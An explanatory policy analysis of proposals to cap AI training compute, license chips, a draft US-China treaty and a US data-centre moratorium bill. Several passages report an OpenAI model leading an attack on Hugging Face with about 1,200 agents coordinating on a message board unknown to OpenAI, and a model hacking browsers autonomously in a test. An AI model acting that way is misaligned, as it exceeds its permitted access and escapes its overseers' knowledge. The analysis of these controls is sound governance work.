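If the same chips trained a model at 40 percent of their peak, a little below the half that Scher and colleagues assume, they would reach the training cap in

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. The speed limit applies to running models and not to training them, so a developer could use more chips and finish sooner.

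A law would also have to define what counts as one operation. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, which many developers now use. Aguirre counts in 16-bit operations and leaves others to work out how to convert the rest. At 16 bits, about 44,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would reach the speed limit. But in a footnote he equates 100 B200s with 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which implies that only 10,000 would reach it. The lower number makes sense only for much less precise arithmetic. If a regulator left this open, companies could choose between limits that differ by a factor of four.

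### Whether anyone has passed them

When Aguirre published the essay, his proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. That is probably still true, but estimates differ. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, used half that amount. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

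Anthropic's figures are much lower. On 4 December its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. His statement allows for exceptions, and in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. He guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. If he is right, that training run would be illegal under Aguirre's cap.

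These figures may also leave out compute that Aguirre would count, such as the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs were then used to train a smaller one. Laboratories usually keep the numbers secret from competitors, so outsiders cannot check. This secrecy is a good argument for his accounting rules, whatever one thinks of the caps, because nobody can enforce a limit on a number only the developer knows.

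Some data centres can already compute far faster than the speed limit. The largest known in mid-2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, seven times the limit, and running at 40 percent of its peak speed it could reach the training cap in about 41 days. Whether it would break the speed limit depends on how its owner uses it. Aguirre measures the speed of an AI system by the computation behind its successive outputs, and treats a cluster running one model steadily as a single system. This definition is hard to apply to a data centre that serves millions of unconnected customers. If each customer's conversation counted separately, nearly all would be well within the limit.

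OpenAI's o3 may have come near the proposed cap even before the essay appeared. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test. It would have had to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve one in the 10 to 100 seconds that a competent person needs, though it could take longer and run more slowly.

### Chips that need a licence

Inspectors cannot watch every chip, so Aguirre wants the chips themselves to enforce the caps. The best-known design comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which proposes an "operating licence" for the chips used in AI data centres. With Aguirre's additions, it would work like this:

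1. The manufacturer builds a security module into each chip. The module controls whether the chip can run, and its owner cannot change it.
2. The owner asks the licence issuer for permission to use the chip. The issuer could be the manufacturer or a regulator.
3. The issuer sends a digitally signed licence that works only on that chip and expires after a set time. Aguirre would also let it expire after a set amount of computation.
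4. The module checks the licence and the chip's built-in software, its firmware. If both are valid and up to date, the chip runs.
5. If the issuer does not renew the licence, the module stops the chip.

The module could also store a list of the other chips its chip may connect to. This would stop an owner from assembling a bigger training cluster than the licence allows.

CNAS designed the licence mainly to enforce export controls. It would do this better than location verification, because a chip that a smuggler had disconnected would stop working once its licence ran out. If the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites had needed licences, the issuer could have refused to renew them until someone showed where the chips were. CNAS argues that such precise enforcement would allow the United States to sell chips more widely.

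Much of the technology exists. Apple can lock a stolen iPhone remotely, and Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock later. Nvidia's AI chips already contain secure cryptographic modules, according to a Wired article quoted by CNAS (2024). The article also describes a 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, which used an Intel processor's security module to block unauthorised use of an AI model.

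The demonstration did not show whether such a module could survive an attack by a government laboratory with physical access to the chip. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not usually built to withstand such attacks. It suggests starting with chips that show signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit, and then working towards chips that resist it. It estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against state attackers as an open problem, and in September 2026 Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described the licence as a proposal that needed hardening. Aguirre's one-year deadline is therefore realistic only for a weak first version.

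The licence issuer would also have a lot of power. In June the US government stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. If it controlled the licences, it could stop a foreign hospital from using its own computers. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license smuggled chips. CNAS says its design needs no secret monitoring or back doors, but later in 2024 it warned that chip controls can also take undesirable forms. It contrasted the security module in iPhones, which protects the customer, with an infamous design from the US National Security Agency.

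Aguirre admits that his system would look much like nationalising computing. He would let the governor see how much computation a chip had done but not the data or the models, and would publish the monitoring software so that anyone could check this. He also suggests requiring several governors to approve a licence together, so that no single government could switch off another's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a separate processor beside the AI chip that could prove to other countries what the chip had done and what it would do. Some such arrangement seems necessary for China to take part. Beijing already limits imports of Nvidia chips, and a licence controlled by Washington would give it a much stronger reason to do so.

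Chips already sold are the hardest to license. Both CNAS and Aguirre suggest adding an early version of the licence through a firmware update, but an owner who wants to avoid the licence can refuse the update unless the chip already has a mechanism that forces it. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, enough for 200 clusters at Aguirre's speed limit. That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, even if licensed chips took only 18 months to develop, there would be six times as much unlicensed computing power by the time they went on sale. Until the old chips wore out, inspectors would have to find the large clusters themselves.

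### Whether a compute cap restrains agents

A compute cap limits the size of a model and how fast it runs, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that an agent can do harm well below both limits. How far an agent acts without supervision depends mostly on its agent program and its permissions, which the cap does not measure.

California's AI safety act, SB 53, already relied on a computing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act did not cover an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. According to IT之家, McCandlish blamed the threshold. He works for a competitor and has no access to OpenAI's training figures, but if he is right, the model was trained with at most a tenth of the computation that Aguirre's cap would allow.

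The speed limit would not have stopped the attack either. Aguirre estimates that a model of GPT-4's generation needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. At that rate, the 1,200 agents on the message board would have used 1 to 12 percent of the limit. The estimate is rough because newer models are more efficient and agents often work faster than people. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the agents' computation would have counted as one total once they began reading each other's messages, because each could then affect what the others did. OpenAI could not have reported the combined total at the time because it did not know about the second board.

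Cheaper models allow far more agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. That is about 100 agents for each H100-equivalent chip in the world in May. At that rate, a company with 900 such chips could run 90,000 agents and stay below the level at which Aguirre would require it to report. Such agents could also do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an open-weight model, working autonomously in a controlled test, hacked six versions of a web browser for about $1,000 each.

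The same limit would also permit more agent work every year. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each FLOP per second therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers this measure to compute alone because it also captures gains in efficiency. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code. Aguirre's compute count includes reinforcement learning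 but does not measure what the model learned from it.

His liability rules and tiers deal with agents more directly. They treat a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it autonomous, which covers any model that would work in an agent program. A small model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably fall into tier 2, because it is autonomous and general but below expert level, and would need a safety case and independent audits before release. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models, and he would have regulators assume that users will remove any guardrails they can. But the stricter liability would fall on the companies that create or host a model, not on the user who puts it in a persistent agent program and leaves it running.

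The exemption for low compute would undo much of this. A developer could avoid strict liability by credibly estimating that its model was below a threshold, which Aguirre would set at least ten times lower than the caps. If it were exactly ten times lower, the training threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it, although the developer would also have to run them at less than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. A training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt far fewer. Anthropic has recommended that figure since June for regulating large developers, and says it would probably affect its own models more than most competitors'. Sacks objects that it could impose costs on smaller companies and give the richest laboratories an advantage.

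## A draft treaty to register AI chips and limit training

Aguirre's training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is probably more than any company has yet used. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a limit a thousand times lower. In November 2025 they published a full draft treaty with a commentary on each of its 15 articles. They believe that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and they want governments to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable until somebody does, which they say could take decades.

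The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. Most of the treaty therefore concerns training runs and chips, which inspectors can measure and count.

### Why the United States and China would lead

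Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later reported a similar gap in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model in October 2026, from China's Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that nearly every other state joins.

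The two countries also have most of the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

Under the draft, the two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Each country would receive everything the technical body learned and check it against its own intelligence, since neither would trust the other or an international agency to do the checking alone.

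Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

The treaty would limit the creation of new general-purpose models, but people could keep using the AI they already have. A company could run its coding agent overnight, and researchers could still develop specialised systems for driving cars or discovering drugs. The treaty has no rules about how existing agents behave, so OpenAI could still run the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

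Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready to sign. They outline gradual steps, starting with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The two countries would then exchange confidential information about their data centres and warn each other of large training runs, and later test inspections and agree on binding limits.

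### The limits on training

Two thresholds divide training runs into three groups:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. The run could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved it in writing. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause.
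- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The treaty would set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using the open-weight ones, but the limit would prevent developers from legally training them into much stronger models.

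The upper threshold is about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low figure because they think a limit that is too high could be catastrophic, and because developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of compute. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. Under that treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

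The draft also specifies how to count less precise arithmetic, which Aguirre left open. It counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its total by switching number formats.

### Finding existing chips

Governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, have very fast connections or work together on a task. The B200, a newer chip, is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H100 by the measure in US export rules, so a single server with eight B200s would need registration.

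The register would list each cluster's location, chips and, where possible, serial numbers, and governments would update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors and monitoring equipment on site. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them over the internet. A university with 50 H100s, for example, could still own them but would have to move them off campus. Moving registered chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

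A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would escape registration. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. At half its peak speed, the cluster would reach the forbidden threshold in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. It would reach 10²² FLOP, where the duty to seek approval begins, in about a week. An owner could therefore break the reporting rule quite easily, but would need a lot of patience to train a forbidden model.

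Larger clusters are much faster, so Scher and colleagues would find them first:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline covers a range of cluster sizes, so some clusters could reach the training threshold well before their deadline. A cluster of 900 chips could reach it in 13 days but would have until day 100, enough time for its owner to finish seven forbidden runs. The schedule also contradicts the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100s.

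Most of the world's computing power would be easy to find, because it belongs to five American companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public tracker, already covers an estimated 44 percent of the total across 86 sites. Governments could also demand sales records from chip makers, question the technicians who install cooling systems, and use satellites to look for substations and waste heat. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had secretly turned one into a data centre.

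### Hidden sites and scattered chips

These methods work less well as sites get smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a whole data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. One hundred H100s would need about 140 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary industrial building.

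Smuggled chips already scattered across China are especially hard to trace because the usual sales records do not show who has them. Scher and colleagues put the number at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. They suggest offering owners compensation or cheap electricity to move their chips to monitored sites, and running sting operations against dealers.

If a government were hiding its own chips, other countries could not rely on its police to find them. The draft offers asylum to people who reveal secret projects, and it allows "challenge inspections", in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters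 of the members of its executive council vote to stop it. Without a similar rule, the two countries would have to rely on spies, satellites and informants to check on each other's secret sites.

### The growing stock of chips

Governments will have more chips to find the longer they wait. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power of the world's total stock tripled in 2025 and was equivalent to about 20 million H100s by May 2026. If it kept growing at the more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would reach the equivalent of 52 million H100s by May 2027 and 135 million a year later.

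Governments that registered 99 percent of AI computing power would miss the equivalent of 200,000 H100s if they had started in May 2026, and 1.35 million if they waited until May 2028. Scher and colleagues argue that this absolute number matters more than the percentage, because a secret training run needs a certain number of chips regardless of how many others exist. Their gradual path to a treaty is therefore risky. A few years of declarations and trial inspections would build trust between the two governments, but meanwhile the number of chips they had to track would grow several times over.

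Governments also could not use public estimates to tell whether 1 percent of chips were missing. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for chip sales mostly run from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times it. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' records, and even those would not show what had happened to every chip after its first sale.

Growth in the number of chips would be easier to manage once the treaty was in force, because so few factories make the parts. Inspectors would follow new chips from the fabrication of the processor and memory through packaging and assembly to a registered data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit annual production, so that a country could not build up a stockpile and then withdraw from the treaty. Sales of chips between members would normally get approval, but each sale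 of a chipmaking machine would need the Council's consent, because a machine can produce chips for years.

### Telling inference from training

Inspectors would also have to check what registered chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a data centre that only runs existing models could use cables too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

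Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, and the developer then uses the results to adjust its parameters. Inspectors who looked only at network traffic might not recognize the first part as training. Military and intelligence sites are another weak point. A government planning a secret project would probably choose one, but the draft would allow fewer foreign visitors there and more automated checks.

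A more basic difficulty is that inference can now help build better AI. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough at research to speed up progress towards superintelligence much. That assumption is much weaker now. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If agents can do forbidden research during permitted inference, inspectors need to know what people ask agents to do. Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive, and give this as a reason to stop before models become that capable.

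### When the same ability needs less compute

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To offset this, the treaty would have to lower its limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second. After three years, it would have to require registration of even a single H100.

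Like Aguirre, Scher and colleagues would lower the limits as algorithms improve, but they argue that this cannot work indefinitely because the limits would eventually fall below what ordinary home computers can do. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

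Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites results for two mathematics tests, where the cost of getting a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one and threefold a year on the other. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also affect prices, so these figures do not measure how much less compute training needs.

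The draft treaty would not restrict inference on an unregistered cluster. At the upper estimate of about 100 agents per H100, for agents that need little compute, 16 chips could run about 1,600 agents, more than used the message board in the July attack on Hugging Face. The treaty might prevent people from building stronger agents, but they could still run large groups of existing ones without telling anyone.

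Distillation is another way round the thresholds. Under the draft, anyone could do it with a strong model from before the treaty:

1. The developer asks the strong model a very large number of questions and saves its answers. This is inference, which the treaty allows.
2. The developer trains a small model on those answers, using less than 10²² FLOP. Nobody has to approve this.
3. The small model can now do some of what the strong one does, and it runs on fewer chips.

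A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the lower threshold therefore allows

10²² ÷ (6 × 8 × 10⁹) = about 2 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or 200 billion. Sixteen H100s could process them in about a week. The draft counts only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the strong model's work in writing the answers would not count. Aguirre's accounting rules would count it, but they would be hard to enforce here, because a developer below the lower threshold has nothing to report.

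A distilled model is usually weaker than the one it learned from, so distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. That spread still matters for a treaty that relies on large chip clusters being rare. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. In subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, a developer who trains a new model only on the original model's correct answers can sometimes make it better than the original.

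### Restricting research

Lowering the thresholds would not be enough, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that could make the thresholds obsolete. The restrictions would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train across many scattered sites, and better ways to design and manufacture AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. It could also restrict entirely different approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

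This would greatly restrict scientific freedom. The draft forbids people to fund, publish or teach prohibited research, so a professor could break the law by explaining a new training method to students. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the compute limits effective. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it, even in a private company. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

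Governments would then have to monitor people as well as chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. That is few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. A small group working on a new approach might need only ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would be hard to detect. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as a centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists.

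The bans could also hinder the research that the halt is meant to allow. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI reliably do what people intend, often study new ways of training general-purpose models. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. The draft's list of permitted research includes medicine, climate modelling and robotics, but not alignment. Officials would have to decide case by case which safety research was too dangerous to publish.

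The research ban would not need to work perfectly. If it slowed progress so that the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, the limit for unregistered clusters would still be about five H100s after three years. But if progress continued as before, governments would have to choose between monitoring home computers and letting the treaty become ineffective.

### Countries that refuse

Members could buy chips and keep using them under supervision, while countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would use diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

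A member with credible evidence could take such action without the Council's prior approval. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

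An attack meant to prevent a catastrophe could start a war. A country that had never joined the treaty would not have promised to tolerate attacks on its data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already use force this way, and that stating the threat openly makes it more likely to deter. Their examples include Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat would be much less credible against Russia, and neither leading member could safely carry it out against the other.

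Countries could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up their registered chips and chipmaking equipment or let inspectors disable them. This requirement would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest an optional measure in which the two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. The switches would make withdrawal less attractive, but an attacker who gained control of one could shut down most of a country's AI.

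### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Much of the draft follows nuclear agreements. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, which shows that inspectors can watch a large international industry for decades. In the United States, the government permanently stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Governments have also set numerical limits on weapons, as in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons.

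Scher and colleagues say that such precedents show their measures are feasible but do not prove the measures would work. In several ways AI would be harder to control than nuclear material. If someone diverts plutonium from a reactor site, inspectors will find less there when they next measure it. But someone can use a chip for forbidden training without moving it from its rack, so counting chips is not enough. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability falls threefold every year. People can also copy a trained model over the internet.

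The nuclear treaty has also survived failures that the AI treaty could not. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons anyway. North Korea joined, refused a special inspection, and later left and tested a bomb. Scher and colleagues think that even one uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, so by their own reasoning the AI treaty has to work every time.

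The AI treaty also differs politically from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the rest promise not to acquire any. The AI treaty would require the two most advanced countries to stop as well. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles and inspected each other's former missile sites. It worked for many years, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

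### Power, lost benefits and the end of the halt

The treaty would give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both. Governments could also misuse the lists of researchers and the central control of chips to watch or punish their opponents. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because whoever builds a superintelligence that obeys them could gain unrivalled power. They think one to ten people could hold that power. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is much weaker if superintelligence is far away, because the surveillance would begin immediately.

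People would also lose whatever benefits stronger AI might have brought. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the costs to industry and financial markets and the loss of America's lead. The benefits are hard to estimate because AI's usefulness can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Exemptions for medicine and other specialised uses would preserve some gains, but not those that depend on better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the loss. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or doubts that the treaty would reduce it much, could reasonably disagree.

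The draft also has no agreed test for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions, including a record of several years of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles. The treaty would last indefinitely, with a review every three years, and either the United States or China could block any change.

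Even a clear test might be hard to pass, because Scher and colleagues expect the most difficult alignment problems to appear only in very advanced AI, which the treaty would prevent anyone from building. Success with weaker models would therefore leave doubt about stronger ones. They prefer a treaty that can last for decades because governments could end it early if the problem proved easier than expected. They suggest that a cautious international project could eventually resume development under global monitoring, but the draft does not specify what evidence would allow the project to begin.

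## The US bill to halt data centre construction and restrict chip exports

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and energy. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill would need approval only from Congress and the president, whereas Scher and colleagues' treaty would not take effect until the United States and China had both signed it.

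The bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity, and a forecast by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that it will automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Ocasio-Cortez gives more immediate reasons in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). She points to government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills, and blames them on the lack of federal AI law.

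### What counts as an AI data centre

Under Sanders's bill, a site is an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". This test has no minimum size.
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

Neighbouring or connected sites under the same control count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a campus into smaller buildings.

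Twenty megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s, including their cooling and other equipment. Running at half their peak speed, these chips would take more than two years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The rack test helps distinguish AI hardware from ordinary servers, which usually draw much less power. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a rack with two such servers would reach the limit.

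The second test is based on power and cooling, which an inspector can check without knowing what the computers are doing. But it would also cover sites that have nothing to do with AI, such as a large bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in liquid. The first test depends on what the site is for, but the bill does not define "at scale", so a university with 50 H100s could not tell from the text whether it was allowed to buy 50 more.

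### What would stop and what could continue

The halt would cover both new projects and work already under way. Existing data centres could keep operating, and the bill sets no limit on what companies train there or how many agents they run.

| Activity in the United States | Under the bill |
|---|---|
| Finishing a half-built 100-megawatt AI data centre | Forbidden |
| Adding a building to an existing AI data centre | Forbidden |
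| Building a 15-megawatt site for ordinary web hosting | Allowed |
| Replacing H100s with B200s at an existing site | Unclear, because the bill does not define "upgrading" |
| Training a larger model on chips already installed | Allowed |

Whether operators may replace old chips with newer models makes a large difference. A B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H100 but draws about 1,000 watts instead of 700. A site already using all its available power could replace every ten H100s with seven B200s and gain about 60 percent more computing capacity. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so officials could reasonably treat this as an upgrade. They would still have to decide what an operator may install when an old chip fails and its model is no longer made. A limit on each site's total processing performance would settle both cases.

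Even a strict rule on upgrades would leave a lot of computing capacity in place. The largest AI data centre known in mid-2026, running at half its peak speed, could train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute in about five and a half months. The halt would therefore slow the growth of computing power but would not prevent the next few generations of larger models.

### The laws that would end it

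The halt would last until Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective, and that do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future
- policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers
- the American people share in the wealth that AI companies generate
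- new or upgraded data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject each project
- data centres receive no government subsidies and create union jobs, with prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships.

Even if Congress met every condition, the moratorium would stay in force unless one of these laws expressly ended it. Congress could also end the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws. The list is best understood as the sponsors' terms for a political bargain.

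Some of the terms are very strict if taken literally. Almost any useful business software displaces somebody's work, and a data centre connected to a grid with gas-fired power stations adds to emissions. If Congress insisted on full compliance, it might never be able to lift the halt.

The approval system covers products before their release, so Congress would have to extend it to internal testing to cover a research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The conditions also do not include a ban on superintelligence, although the findings quote the 2025 statement calling for one.

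### The Energy Department's inspections

The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering its finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and jobs. To check this information and enforce the halt, the department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. It could also make future permits depend on compliance.

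Officials could easily spot a new building in satellite images, but they would have to go inside to find new chips. The bill's long list of reporting requirements leaves out the number and type of chips. Energy use is a poor substitute for this information, since an operator can install better chips without using more power. Inspectors would need an inventory from the day the halt began, which they could get by demanding purchase records.

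The bill sets no fines. Withholding a future permit would not deter a company that already had all the buildings it needed, and local governments issue many of the permits anyway. The federal government could presumably ask a court to stop illegal construction, but a company that had secretly replaced its chips might already have used the new ones to train a model.

### Which countries could still buy chips

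The export ban would start as soon as the bill became law and would have no end date. It would cover computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere. The Commerce Department would have to block shipments of this hardware to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the construction halt. The ban would also apply to resales between foreign countries and transfers within one. Existing controls mainly target China and let officials license some sales, but this ban makes no provision for licences and would treat Britain and Japan the same way as China.

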